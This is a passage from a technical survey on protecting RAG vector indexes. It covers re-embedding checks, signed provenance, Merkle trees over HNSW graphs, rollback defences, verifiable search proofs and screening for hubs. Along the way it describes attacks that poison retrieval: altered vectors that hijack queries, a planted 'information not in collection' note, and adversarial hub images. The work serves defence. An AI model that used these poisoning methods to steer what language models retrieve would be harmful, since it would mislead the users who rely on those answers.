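| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.904 (8-bit MiniLM) | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% |

These shares cover only questions whose correct passage ranked first before the attack, and they assume the attacker knows each question's exact wording. An attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage could hijack 4.5% and 2.3% of the queries at a tolerance of 0.999. The competitor is the closest wrong passage, which may be harmless or nearly identical to the correct one.

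Planting a particular text is harder. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried to bring a fixed note, which stated that the requested information was not in the collection, into the top three results for 100 questions. They succeeded for 2% of the questions at a tolerance of 0.999 and for 94% at the 8-bit tolerance, where the share of questions that the language model answered correctly fell from 75% to 39%. A tolerance of 0.999 seems adequate against an off-topic note, but it leaves many queries open to an attacker who only wants to reorder similar passages. Operators can measure their exposure without staging an attack, because the margins depend only on untampered vectors and typical queries.

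Compressed indexes need a different comparison because compression shifts the stored vectors. A check that allows for the largest shift caused by compression alone leaves 2% to 15% of queries vulnerable when the index stores each number in 8 bits, 55% to 89% with 4 bits, and practically all with product quantization. In a Faiss index of 57,638 documents compressed by product quantization, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis altered one document's codes for each of 60 queries. All the altered vectors passed the check, and the chosen document ranked first for 25% of the queries.

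Their solution is to compare the compressed codes instead of the vectors. The checker embeds the text, compresses the result with a codebook from a trusted source, and requires the stored codes to match. If a recomputed value is so close to a rounding boundary that hardware differences could change how it rounds, the checker also accepts the neighbouring code. It then overwrites the stored codes with its own, so that an attacker gains nothing from these borderline cases. This check caught all 60 altered vectors and, once calibrated, rejected no honest vector in their samples. Honest codes matched exactly more often when the compression was coarser. For BGE-M3, 91% of vectors matched exactly with 8-bit storage, and all of them did with product quantization.

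### Checking every vector or a sample

How long a full check takes depends on the embedding model. At the speeds Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured on a laptop's graphics processor, re-embedding a million documents would take about half an hour with MiniLM and about 26 hours with BGE-M3. An operator may prefer to check a sample. *Lit2Vec* (2026), which describes a corpus of chemistry papers, does this by re-embedding a random subset of paragraphs and reporting any whose similarity falls below a threshold.

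Sampling is a poor way to find a targeted attack. Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 vectors are bad and the operator checks a random 1%. The check has a 99% chance of missing each bad vector, so the chance of catching at least one is only about 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and catching one does not reveal the other nine. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the operator would need to check about 26% of the index.

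The operator could check a different 1% each night and cover the whole index in 100 nights, but searches might return the bad vectors in the meantime. A small sample is enough to detect widespread faults. If someone had embedded a tenth of the index with the wrong model, a 1% sample would contain about 1,000 of the affected vectors.

It is better to embed every text again when its vector enters the index, compare the two vectors, and store a hash of each vector that passes. Later checks only need to recompute the hash, which takes much less compute than running the model. Sampling can still test for faults in the process itself, such as a checker that has stopped running.

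### Existing standards

Several existing standards could carry parts of such a record. W3C PROV is a general vocabulary for describing how data came about. C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches signed histories to media files. Two software security standards, in-toto and SLSA, describe a program's build process. OpenSSF Model Signing covers machine-learning model files.

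| Standard | What it records | Signature | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Which items derive from which, and through what activities | None of its own | A single chunk, if the operator describes each one |
| C2PA | Statements about a file's origin and edits, tied to the file by a hash | Yes | Normally a whole file |
| in-toto with SLSA | Who produced an item, from which inputs and with which settings | Yes | Anything with a hash, including a chunk or vector |
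| OpenSSF Model Signing | A list of files with their hashes | Yes | Model and dataset files |

*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) summarises W3C PROV as a way to describe entities, activities and derivations. This vocabulary fits well because a chunk can be an entity and embedding can be an activity. But unless the description is signed separately, anyone who can edit it can rewrite the history. *GraphRAGProv* (2026) can trace a fact to the exact position of a supporting quotation in the source. A language model extracts facts from texts and supplies a quotation for each, and a program searches the source for that quotation. If the program can't find it, the fact does not count as having exact evidence. The method traces answers back to their sources but does not sign the provenance record.

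C2PA can sign a source document but is less suited to chunks. A chunk's hash can't match the hash of the document it came from, so a checker needs the saved document and the chunk's character range. For datasets, C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a separate signed file that lists every data file and its hash.

C2PA can also hide the signed history inside plain text as invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for this method, the specification reserves it for cases where nothing else is feasible. During indexing, a parser might strip those characters, or the embedding model might read them as part of the text. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) also criticises C2PA because its integrity guarantee does not cover bytes that the signed history marks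 as excluded.

in-toto and SLSA come closest to what an index needs. An in-toto statement consists of one or more subjects, a type, and content of that type, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains. SLSA supplies one such type, which records the builder, the build definition, the parameters and the dependencies, according to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026). An operator could treat embedding as a build, with the vector's hash as the subject, the embedding service as the builder, the chunk size and length limit as parameters, and the source file and model as dependencies. Wanger prefers to divide the work, with in-toto covering the steps up to embedding and VectorPin covering each finished vector.

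Model signing supplies the hash for one field of the record. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed list that can cover a model's weights, configuration, tokeniser and datasets. A valid signature shows who published these files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't cover the model's output, so it doesn't show whether a particular vector came from that model.

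Records are useful only if a program acts on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate that verifies the signatures and in-toto statements for each model or dataset before it enters a trusted system, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. An operator could put a similar gate in front of an index and include the re-embedding check among its tests.

### Attacks that leave the record valid

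If an attacker edits a public web page shortly before the operator fetches it, every check passes, because the provenance record correctly gives the address, time and hash of the edited page, and the vector correctly represents the false text. Most of the text attacks in the previous section are of this kind. *Beyond the Document* (2026) notes that a signature authenticates the signed statement, not the underlying facts. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, likewise rules out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". Once someone discovers the false text, the operator can still use the record to find every chunk from the same page.

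A list of trusted sources lowers this risk, but an attacker who takes over one of those sources is then trusted too. Stricter rules for changing texts than for adding them limit the damage. In the update scheme that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested, one key can add texts, but changing or deleting an existing text requires signatures from several editors. The scheme rejected all 12 attempts to break its structural rules.

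It did less well with the content of new texts. A language model used to check for contradictions with existing texts wrongly quarantined a harmless addition, and the screen mishandled a poisoned one that did not overlap with anything in the collection. In a separate test, the model tended to classify a near-copy with one changed fact as consistent with the original. Sensitive subjects probably still need human approval.

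With a stolen signing key, an attacker can produce valid records for any text and vector. The re-embedding check still exposes mismatched vectors because it doesn't depend on the key, but it won't expose false text whose vector was computed correctly. After discovering the theft, the operator has to decide which signatures to trust. The operator can't rely on the date in a record, because the thief can write any date. A trusted time-stamp, which C2PA also supports, comes from an outside service and proves that a record existed by a certain moment. The operator can keep records time-stamped before the theft and should review the rest. Changing keys regularly reduces the number of records that one stolen key puts in doubt.

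If someone plants a backdoor in the embedding model before its maker signs the files, neither the signature check nor the re-embedding check will detect it. The operator can still use the record's model field to find every vector that has to be replaced.

Li, Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker can upload an altered copy of an existing dataset, and a signature on that copy may show only that the attacker published it. When an imported dataset includes ready-made vectors, the safest course is to keep the texts, discard the vectors and embed everything again with the operator's own model. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend this wherever the hardware allows, and embedding 1,745 short passages took 73 seconds on a Raspberry Pi. They suggest comparing the old vectors with the new ones before discarding them, since a mismatch is evidence of tampering. Without the texts, nobody can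 run this check, and an operator has little reason to trust the vectors.

A dataset may also arrive as a finished HNSW index. Embedding the texts again verifies the vectors but not the neighbour lists, so the operator should rebuild the graph from the checked vectors.

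## Hash the records, the neighbour lists and the index files

The signature on a provenance record protects one text and its vector. It does not cover the links between records, the entry point or the index settings, and signature checks still pass if a whole record is deleted. To detect these changes, an operator has to hash the rest of the index too, and update the hashes as records are added or deleted.

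In the earlier example graph, the first four records form the chain A–B–C–D, and C, at (6, 0), links to B and D. If the operator hashed only C's text, an intruder could move its vector to (0, 6) and the hash would still match. A hash of the text and vector together would reveal that change, but not a change to C's links. The intruder could replace C's link to D with a link to A, and because no other record links to D, a search that starts at A would never reach it. The hash must therefore also cover C's neighbour list. An intruder could also move the entry point without changing any record, so the operator needs another hash for the data that belong to the index as a whole.

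### A fixed byte form

As in VectorPin, the same content must always produce the same bytes. One workable form for a whole index is the following.

| Part | Bytes to hash |
|---|---|
| Record identifier | Its length, then the identifier as UTF-8 text |
| Source text | The SHA-256 hash of the text, with accented letters in one standard form |
| Vector | The number of dimensions, then each number as a four-byte float, lowest byte first |
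| Metadata | Total length, then field names in alphabetical order with their values, without spaces |
| Neighbour lists | For each layer, the layer's number, the number of neighbours and their identifiers in ascending order |
| Header, one per index | Version number, record count, entry point, distance measure, normalisation, M, efConstruction, efSearch, and the hashes of the embedding model and any compression codebook |

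Without the lengths, the identifier "doc1" followed by the value "23" would give the same bytes as "doc12" followed by "3". Sorting the neighbours does no harm, because their order affects an HNSW search only when two records are equally far from the query. Wanger warns that even writing an empty field as "null" instead of omitting it, or adding a line break at the end, makes a valid signature fail.

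Some of the stored data should stay out of the hash. *SHINE* (2025), a paper on spreading one HNSW graph over the memory of several machines, describes a typical layout. Each record has a header with its identifier, its highest layer and a lock bit, followed by a neighbour list for each layer, with the list's length in front. A program sets the lock bit whenever it edits the record's links, so hashing the bit would cause false alarms. The neighbours are stored as 64-bit pointers that combine a machine's number with a memory address. A program should translate these into record identifiers before hashing, because moving a record to another machine changes the pointers to it but not which records are linked.

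The hash must cover the data the search uses, which may differ from what the database returns. Wanger found that Qdrant returns a vector at full precision even when it also keeps an 8-bit copy for searching. A hash of the returned vector does not cover the 8-bit copy, so the operator should hash both.

Hashes should cover the stored bytes rather than recomputed ones, since a recomputed vector rarely matches the original to the last bit. A rebuilt HNSW graph will normally have a different hash too, even without tampering.

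*Valori* (Gudur, 2025) describes software that tries to make graphs reproducible. It converts vectors to fixed-point numbers, which every processor adds in the same way. It also inserts records in order of identifier and starts every search from the first record. In a test with 10,000 vectors, a snapshot from one machine kept the same hash when a machine with a different type of processor loaded it. But the test copied a finished snapshot, so it doesn't show that two machines would build the same graph independently. With ordinary HNSW, the operator should hash the graph in use and sign a new hash after every rebuild.

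### A Merkle tree over four records

Hashing a million records separately leaves the operator with a million hashes to protect. A Merkle tree reduces them to one, called the root. A program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only the root remains.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function with results from 0 to 996. The running total starts at 0. For each number in the input, the function multiplies the total by 31, adds the number, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. This function is too weak for real use because anyone could find another record with the same result.

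Records A to D have identifiers 1 to 4. The input for each is its identifier, its number of neighbours, their identifiers and its two coordinates. For brevity, it omits the text, metadata and layer numbers. The last column shows the result after an intruder replaces C's link to D with a link to A.

| Item | Input | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 0, 0 | 108 | 108 |
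| B | 2, 2, 1, 3, 3, 0 | 59 | 59 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 4, 6, 0 (now 3, 2, 1, 2, 6, 0) | 293 | 484 |
| D | 4, 1, 3, 9, 0 | 251 | 251 |
| A and B | 108, 59 | 416 | 416 |
| C and D | 293, 251 (now 484, 251) | 361 | 300 |
| Root | 416, 361 (now 416, 300) | 296 | 235 |

Someone who knows that the correct root is 296 will notice the change without keeping any other hash. With a saved copy of the tree, they can also find the changed record quickly. The roots differ, so they check the next level, where the hash covering A and B matches but the one covering C and D doesn't. They then compare the hashes of C and D and find that only C has changed. In a tree over a million records, the same search takes 20 steps.

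The root also lets someone check one record without the rest of the index. To check C, they recompute the root from C itself, D's hash (251) and the combined hash of A and B (416). For a million records, they would need 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes in all. A matching root shows that the record belongs to the index, but not that a search should have returned it.

In a real tree, the program should also put one fixed byte in front of each record before hashing it and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

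### The cost of an insertion

A tree of depth 20 holds up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records. Inserting a record with 16 neighbours on the base layer changes up to 17 records, because HNSW adds the new record to each neighbour's list. Each changed record has 20 hashes above it, so the program recomputes up to 17 record hashes and at most 17 × 20 = 340 inner hashes. If a neighbour's list overflows and HNSW drops a link from it, the bound still holds, because the list of the record at the other end doesn't change.

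The number is lower in practice because the paths to the root overlap. If the 17 records lie at random positions in the tree, the program recomputes about 272 inner hashes on average. Even 340 hashes cover only about 22 kilobytes of input, so the work is small compared with running an embedding model. When M is 16, about one record in 16 also appears on the layer above the base. Linking it there can change up to 16 more records, which raises the limit to 33 × 20 = 660.

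The program can hash a record's text, vector, metadata and neighbour lists separately, then hash those results together, so that it doesn't have to reread a long vector each time a link changes. Zhou and colleagues do something similar for HNSW, hashing a record's neighbour list on each layer separately and combining the results into the record's hash.

Deletions can require more rehashing. HNSW limits how many links a record has to other records, but not how many other records link to it, so deleting a heavily linked record and repairing the graph may change thousands of neighbour lists. Many systems at first only mark the record as deleted, which changes just that record's hash if the hash covers the mark. The program should keep an empty place in the tree for a deleted record, because closing the gap would shift later records and change far more hashes.

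Operators rarely need to sign a new root after every insertion and can instead sign one for each batch. The program that updates the tree should then compute the new root from the old one and a list of approved changes. If it hashes whatever the database contains when the batch ends, the signature will also cover any changes an intruder has made since the last one.

### Which attackers each method can expose

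A whole-file hash is simple and covers every byte, including any field the record format leaves out. It suits backups and finished index files. It is impractical for an index that changes all day, because every new link means reading the whole file again, and the vectors alone take up about 3 gigabytes for a million records of 768 numbers each. A mismatch also doesn't show which record changed.

A more serious weakness of ordinary hashes is that anyone can compute them. An intruder who can edit a record can usually also replace its hash if both are stored in the same database. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key, without which the intruder can't produce a valid value. But anyone who checks a keyed hash needs the same key and could forge values with it. A signature avoids this because it is checked with a public key, which can't be used to make new signatures.

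| Method | Storage fault | Intruder with write access to the database | Malicious operator of a hosted index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | Exposes the fault but not its place | Exposes changes only if the intruder can't replace the reference hash | Useful only if the owner can download the file and hash it |
| Hash of each record | Exposes the damaged record | Same condition, and it misses the deletion of a record with its hash | Useful only if the owner keeps the hashes and checks the records |
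| Keyed hash of each record | Exposes the damaged record | Exposes edits if the key is elsewhere, but misses deletions and the return of an old record with its old hash | None if the operator has the key |
| Signed Merkle root with a version number | Exposes the damaged record if a copy of the tree exists | Exposes edits, deletions and old versions if the checker knows the current version | Exposes altered records if the owner alone has the signing key and users check against the root |

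A signed root can't by itself show that a hosted service searched the index properly, because an operator could leave every record intact and still skip part of the search.

The reference root belongs on a separate system with its own login, ideally one where entries can be added but not edited. *A distributed Integrity Catalog for digital repositories* (2014) describes this approach for digital archives, with copies of an archive's hashes sent to remote machines so that the archive can recover them after damage or an attack. The program that checks the index also needs protection, because an intruder who can change its code can make it report success.

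Wanger suggests verifying signatures when the system retrieves a record, and again in a nightly or hourly job over the whole store. The regular job would catch direct writes to the disk, restored backups and differences between copies. It would also check records that the system never retrieves, including those an attacker has hidden.

### Rollback and deletion

A rollback replaces the current index with an older one. Suppose the operator published version 41 on Monday and added a safety warning in version 42 on Tuesday. On Wednesday, an intruder restores Monday's files with Monday's root and signature. Every hash matches and the signature is valid, but the warning is missing.

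*Overlay Indexes* (2019) explains why the mathematics can't prevent this. A Merkle tree lets a user check that a result agrees with one version of the data, identified by a hash they already trust, but they have to learn which version is current some other way. In *V3DB*, Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe a search service that publishes a Merkle root and a hash of the compression codebook for each version of its index. They list answering from an outdated version among the threats, and note that a provider may want to leave out recent unfavourable items. Their method ties an answer to a published version, but leaves it to signed bulletins or transparency logs to establish which version is current.

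The simplest defence is to sign the version number with the root and have every checker store the highest number it has accepted. A checker that has accepted version 42 will then reject version 41. It must store the number outside the index, or a rollback will reset that too. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis use such a counter on their offline devices, along with a transparency log, which is an append-only list of everything the publisher has issued. A new device has no earlier number to compare, so it needs the log or an expiry date in the signed header. Users who compare their copies of the log can also discover whether a publisher has shown them different versions.

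After an attack, an operator may want to restore an older index. The safe way is to sign the old content again under a new, higher version number. Lowering the minimum version the checkers accept would let an attacker roll the index back too.

The Merkle root also exposes silent deletion, because removing a record changes the root. To find out which record is missing, the operator needs a saved list of identifiers and their hashes. Checking the record count in the header is a quick first test. An intruder can defeat it by adding a useless record for each one removed, but the root would still change. A legitimate deletion needs an entry in the list of approved changes, or the operator can't distinguish it from an attack.

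### What vector databases offer

The documentation of three widely used products describes checks for damaged files and for copies that no longer match. These checks are designed for reliability and offer limited protection against an attacker.

Elasticsearch adds a CRC32 checksum to most of the data it writes, according to Elastic's *Troubleshoot data corruption*. CRC32 is good at detecting random errors from faulty storage, but it uses no key, so anyone who edits a file can compute a matching value. Elasticsearch also rarely verifies the checksum, because doing so requires reading the whole file, and Elastic warns that corruption can go unnoticed for many months. Elastic's *Verify repository integrity API* describes an option to verify the checksum of every data file in a backup, which is off by default because it can be extremely slow and resource-intensive.

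Qdrant can save a collection as a snapshot, which its *Snapshots* page describes as an archive of the data and configuration on one node. An operator with several nodes therefore needs a separate snapshot and hash for each. Qdrant accepts a SHA-256 hash with an uploaded snapshot and checks the file against it before restoring, but Qdrant's *Recover from an uploaded snapshot (collection)* lists the hash as optional. The hash helps only if it comes from a trusted source, and it doesn't show whether the snapshot is the latest one. Operators should also check the priority setting when they restore a clean snapshot. By default, Qdrant gives priority to data already in the cluster over data in the snapshot, so poisoned records on other nodes could survive the restoration.

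Weaviate uses a Merkle tree to find and repair differences between copies of the same data on several machines, according to its *Consistency* documentation. Weaviate's *Async Replication* says that comparisons run every 30 seconds by default, and since version 1.38 the feature has been on by default for every collection with more than one copy. The tree is based on the time of each object's latest update, so the comparison would probably miss a vector that an intruder changed on disk without changing that time. If the intruder made the change through the normal interface, Weaviate would treat it as the latest version and copy it to the other machines.

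The comparison covers only data objects, not the search graph. According to Weaviate, the list of results depends on the local indexes of the machine that handles the query and any other machines that hold part of the data. The strictest read consistency setting doesn't change this, because it applies only when Weaviate fetches the objects on the list. An altered neighbour list on one machine could therefore affect its results even when all copies of the objects agree.

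Replication can also spread an intruder's deletion to every copy, because by default Weaviate settles a conflict between a deletion and an update in favour of the later one. Under another setting, it may restore an object that is missing from some copies, including a poisoned record that the operator had removed. Operators who want protection against intruders have to add their own hashes and signatures and store the reference values elsewhere.

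### Poison that was there before the hash

A hash captures the state of the data at one moment. A record that was already poisoned then will pass every later check as long as it stays unchanged. If an operator starts hashing an existing index, the first root will therefore include any poisoned records already in it.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis encountered this limit in an earlier study of signed update packages, where a poisoned package with a valid signature passed every check. Re-embedding a text can still reveal a vector that doesn't match it, but detecting false text requires checking the content.

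Links have the same problem. When someone inserts an adversarial neighbour through the normal route, the neighbour lists of genuine records change. The program then updates the hashes of those records, and the operator signs a root that covers the new links. The operator can use the hashes to confirm that an approved insertion caused the changes, but not to check whether the graph has become worse at finding genuine records.

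Saved hashes are useful after someone discovers a poisoned record. If the operator kept a list of record hashes for each of the last 30 nights, and the record stayed in the index once it arrived, a binary search through the lists takes at most five comparisons to find the night it first appeared. The operator can then look at what else arrived that night, and knows which older versions of the index don't contain the record.

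## Check that a remote service ran the search it claims

Companies often store an index with a cloud provider that also runs the searches. Even when a signed Merkle root protects every record, the provider can save money by stopping a search early or skipping neighbours. The provider could also rank the results it prefers first, a risk raised in *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026), a paper on proving searches correct.

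For example, in the five-record graph from the first section, an honest search for (10, 0) follows the chain A–B–C–D–T and returns T, at a distance of 0.5. A provider that stops one step early returns D, at a distance of 1. D is a genuine record with a valid Merkle proof, so a user who checks only the returned record can't tell that the search stopped early.

### Three parties and a definition

Zhou and colleagues divide the work among three parties. The data owner builds the index, signs the root of its Merkle tree, and gives the index and tree to a service. The client sends queries to the service and checks the answers. Zhou and colleagues assume that the owner and the client are honest, but that the service may cheat in any way.

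They define security through an imagined contest. An attacker plays the service and may choose both the database and the query. A trusted party builds the index from that database and runs the agreed search to find the correct result. The attacker then submits a result with a proof, and wins if the result is incorrect but the client's check accepts it. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. A rejected answer doesn't count as a win, so a service that refuses to answer does not violate the definition.

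The correct result is whatever the agreed algorithm returns, even if it misses the nearest record. Some older schemes prove that no closer record exists in the data, but Zhou and colleagues consider such proofs to require too much computation to be practical for high-dimensional vectors. The algorithm must also be deterministic, and the client must know its settings, or the service could use a smaller efSearch than the owner intended.

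### Replay the search on the client

In the basic scheme, the service sends the client every record whose distance to the query it computed during the search. Each record contains an identifier, a neighbour list and the full vector, and the service includes the hashes needed to recompute the Merkle root. The client checks the root and the entry point against the owner's signature, then runs the same search on the records it received. It accepts the answer only if it gets the same result and the search never needs a record that the service left out.

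This catches the provider that returned D. If the provider sends A, B, C and D, the client's search reaches D, finds T in D's neighbour list, and rejects the answer because the provider didn't send T. The provider can't remove T from the list without changing D's hash.

However, the client has to download a lot of data. Zhou and colleagues tested the scheme on OpenAI3072, a collection of 999,000 text vectors with 3,072 numbers each. The proof data for one query was 77.61 MB, of which 93.1% was raw vectors. At four bytes per number, each vector takes 12,288 bytes, so the client received roughly 5,900 vectors, or 0.6% of the collection. Data transfer took 72.8% of the total time.

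Zhou and colleagues report that two 2024 schemes, ANNProof and one by Wang and colleagues, also make the client replay the search from raw vectors. ANNProof divides the Merkle tree into parts, but in Zhou and colleagues' tests it took about as long as the basic scheme.

### Prove distances without sending vectors

Zhou and colleagues' own scheme, VIDA, keeps the replay but lets the client verify distances without receiving the vectors. The squared Euclidean distance between a record's vector x and the query q is |x|² + |q|² − 2⟨x, q⟩, where |x| is the length of x and ⟨x, q⟩ is the inner product. The client can compute |q|, and the owner includes |x| in the record's hash, so the client is missing only the inner product. The same is true for cosine similarity.

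To let the client check the inner product, the owner replaces the vector in the hash with a commitment, a short value that ties the owner to one vector because nobody can feasibly find another with the same commitment. The service sends this commitment (32 bytes on the elliptic curve that VIDA uses), the claimed inner product, and an inner-product argument, which is a short proof that the committed vector and the query have that inner product. The client still receives the full vectors of the final results and checks them against their commitments.

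Thousands of separate proofs would be slow to make and check, so VIDA combines them. Suppose two records have inner products of 5 and 7 with the query. The service multiplies the first vector by a number r and the second by r², adds them, and proves the sum's inner product with the query. With r = 3, the correct total is 3 × 5 + 9 × 7 = 78. A service that claimed 6 and 7 would need a total of 81, which it couldn't prove.

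False claims of 8 and 6 would also give 78, but only because r is 3. To prevent this, both sides compute r by hashing all the commitments and claimed inner products, so changing a claim also changes r. In a real system, r is far too large for a service to find false claims that match by trial and error. The client can combine the commitments in the same way as the vectors, so it needs to check only one proof. On OpenAI3072, combining the proofs made the whole process 23.3 times faster.

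### Match the Merkle tree to the graph

An ordinary Merkle tree arranges records by identifier. Records that a search visits together may lie far apart in the tree, so their proofs share few hashes. Zhou and colleagues replace it with a Merkle spanning tree (MeST), which starts at the graph's entry point and follows its links outwards. Each record becomes the child of a record one link closer to the entry point. If several records could be the parent, the owner chooses the nearest by vector distance.

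Each record's entry in the tree also contains the identifiers, commitments and vector lengths of its graph neighbours. Once the client has verified one entry, it can check the distances to all those neighbours without separate Merkle proofs. In an example with 12 records, the search computes distances to seven. The basic scheme proves all seven with four extra hashes, while MeST proves three with two.

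For HNSW, the owner builds one tree from the links of all layers but hashes each layer's neighbour list separately, so the service sends only the lists that the search used. MeST reduced VIDA's total time by an average of 46% across the test collections.

An optional version also reduces the number of exact distances to prove. The owner stores a compressed code for each vector, from which anyone can compute a lower bound on the vector's distance to the query. If this bound is greater than the distance of the farthest record in the search's current list of best results, the vector can't improve the list and the service skips it. The client recomputes the bound from the code, which the Merkle tree also covers, and checks that skipping the vector was justified at that point in the search. The security proof for this version assumes that the true distance is never below the bound.

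### Costs for the client, service and owner

Zhou and colleagues tested VIDA on six collections of 999,000 to 200 million vectors, with 512 to 4,096 numbers per vector. VIDA with MeST was faster than ANNProof on all six. The largest gain was on OpenAI3072 at the highest recall target, where it was 6.6 times faster and reduced data transfer by 99.2%.

The table shows the total time per query on OpenAI3072 over a 40-megabit connection, and how many times longer that is than over a 1,000-megabit connection. Connection speed mainly affects transfer time, so the difference between the two times gives a rough estimate of the data sent.

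| Scheme | Time at 40 megabits per second | Ratio to time at 1,000 megabits | Estimated data per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANNProof | 16.7 s | 11.7 | 80 MB |
| ANNProof with quantized bounds | 3.6 s | 8.5 | 17 MB |
| VIDA with MeST | 0.63 s | 1.2 | 0.5 MB |
| VIDA with MeST and quantized bounds | 0.82 s | 2.8 | 3 MB |

Quantized bounds made VIDA faster on the fast connection but slower on the slow one, probably because the compressed codes take up more space than the commitments they replace. VIDA also has less advantage in small searches. When both schemes used quantized bounds to return ten results, ANNProof was faster at every recall target up to 0.90. At 0.75, it took 118 milliseconds and VIDA took 242. RAG systems often retrieve only five or ten passages, so their operators should test both schemes before choosing VIDA, which is more complicated.

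VIDA requires more initial work from the owner than ANNProof does. Its index took 5.5 times as long to build, on average, and its authentication data took up 116% more space. These figures are for a single build and don't include updates. Adding a record requires a new commitment as well as the usual rehashing and signing. Replacing the vector of a heavily linked record would take more work, because its commitment appears in the entry of every record that links to it. The owner also has to compute or check the new links, since signing links chosen by an untrusted service would defeat the purpose of signing them.

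An owner who keeps a complete copy of the index can take the simpler option of rerunning a sample of queries and comparing the results, but clients without a copy can't.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

VIDA reveals part of the index to the client, including the neighbour lists of the records the search examined. A company that sells access to a private collection may not accept that. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the service ran the search correctly without revealing the private data. The client checks a short proof instead of replaying the search, but the service has to do much more work.

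These proof systems need a computation with a fixed number of steps. IVF suits them better than HNSW because an IVF search can always examine the same number of cells. In V3DB, Qiu and colleagues combine IVF with product quantization, move vectors between cells until none is overfull, and pad every cell to the same size. The service makes a proof only when a client challenges an answer. For an index with room for 65,536 vectors, one proof took 24 seconds and 447 GiB of memory, but checking it took 11 milliseconds.

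V3DB returned the true nearest record first for only 50% of queries on SIFT1M, a standard set of one million image vectors. An ordinary index with the same settings did no better, so the proof didn't cause the low accuracy. Updates are slow because the operator must rearrange the cells and publish a new commitment for each version. For one million vectors of 960 numbers, the rearrangement increased the build time from about 6 minutes to 76.

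*zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves HNSW searches instead. Atlas, by Avramov and colleagues, does too, but makes the search easier to prove by replacing HNSW's two lists with one and marking the records already examined. Avramov and colleagues prove that this gives the same result. With the same settings and one processor thread, on processors of similar speed, a proof took 18.6 seconds in Atlas and 51.5 seconds in zkRAG. Atlas also hides how many steps the search took on each layer, whereas zkRAG reveals it.

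Atlas sets a maximum number of steps, so unusually long searches end early. With a limit high enough for 95% of queries, the share of queries that found the true nearest record fell by less than one percentage point on the collections with whole-number vectors. Converting other vectors to 8-bit numbers lowered that share by up to 5.2 points. The service processes the whole index once in advance. After that, the computation needed for a proof depends on the length of the search and the size of the vectors rather than on the number of records.

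The following results come from a server with 96 processor cores, using settings that found the true nearest record for more than 90% of queries.

| Collection | Records | Numbers per vector | Time to make a proof | Time to check it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT1M | 1 million | 128 | 0.80 s | 0.04 s | 16.5 kB |
| BIGANN-100M | 100 million | 128 | 1.98 s | 0.07 s | 16.5 kB |
| GIST1M | 1 million | 960 | 36.66 s | 1.94 s | 75.5 kB |

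Text embeddings usually have many more than 128 numbers. In a RAG test with the embedding model BGE-M3, Atlas took 13.3 seconds per proof. Reducing each vector to 128 numbers cut this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answer score by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100. Proving every answer at these speeds would be too slow for most chat systems, so V3DB's approach of proving only challenged answers seems more practical. Clients should challenge some answers at random as well as those that look wrong, because a shortened search can still return plausible results.

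*VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers IVF search over uncompressed vectors. *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines verification with encrypted search to protect the query, whereas clients send queries to Atlas unencrypted.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the service's answer is what the named algorithm returns when run with the agreed settings on the index the owner or provider committed to. It doesn't show that the index is sound. In Zhou and colleagues' definition, the attacker may choose the database. If the database contains a poisoned text that ranks first for a question, the correct result includes that text, and an honest service can produce a valid proof for that result.

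VIDA and Atlas can show that a search followed the links in an index, but not that those links lead to the nearest record. Suppose C's neighbour list already pointed to A instead of D when the owner signed the index. An honest search for (10, 0) would stop at C and miss both D and T. The client's replay would stop there too, so the client would accept the answer.

V3DB and Atlas don't need an honest owner, because the provider commits to its own index. The provider then can't change the index for a particular query without being noticed, but it could have poisoned the index before committing to it. Avramov and colleagues treat checking whether the links connect nearby vectors as a separate problem, which they say existing techniques can address.

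The proofs also start from the query's vector, not its text. If the service runs the embedding model, it could turn a question about ladder safety into a vector for recipes and prove that it searched correctly for recipes. Clients should compute the query vector themselves or require a separate proof that the service used the agreed model.

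## Screen new records that would attract unrelated queries

Even a search that works correctly can return poisoned records if they are in the index, so an operator also needs to screen records before adding them. The vector alone can show whether a record ranks high for unrelated queries. A text about ladder safety should rank high for questions about ladders and low for questions about tax. A record that ranks high for both is probably a hub, meaning that it attracts many unrelated queries. Screening for hubs doesn't require anyone to judge whether a text is true, but it is much better at finding records that attract many queries than records aimed at a single question.

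### Natural and adversarial hubs

Collections of embeddings contain some hubs even without an attacker. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used 25,000 captions to search 5,000 photographs, with an embedding model that puts text and images in the same vector space. The average photograph ranked first for five captions, and the most popular one for 102. After the researchers altered an image, changing each colour value by at most 16 out of 255, it ranked first for an average of 21,136 captions.

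To make this hub, they averaged the vectors of 100 randomly chosen captions. A program then adjusted the image until its vector was as close as possible to that average. The method works because correct matches are often weak. A photograph and its caption had an average cosine similarity of only 0.311, while the altered image reached 0.392 with unrelated captions.

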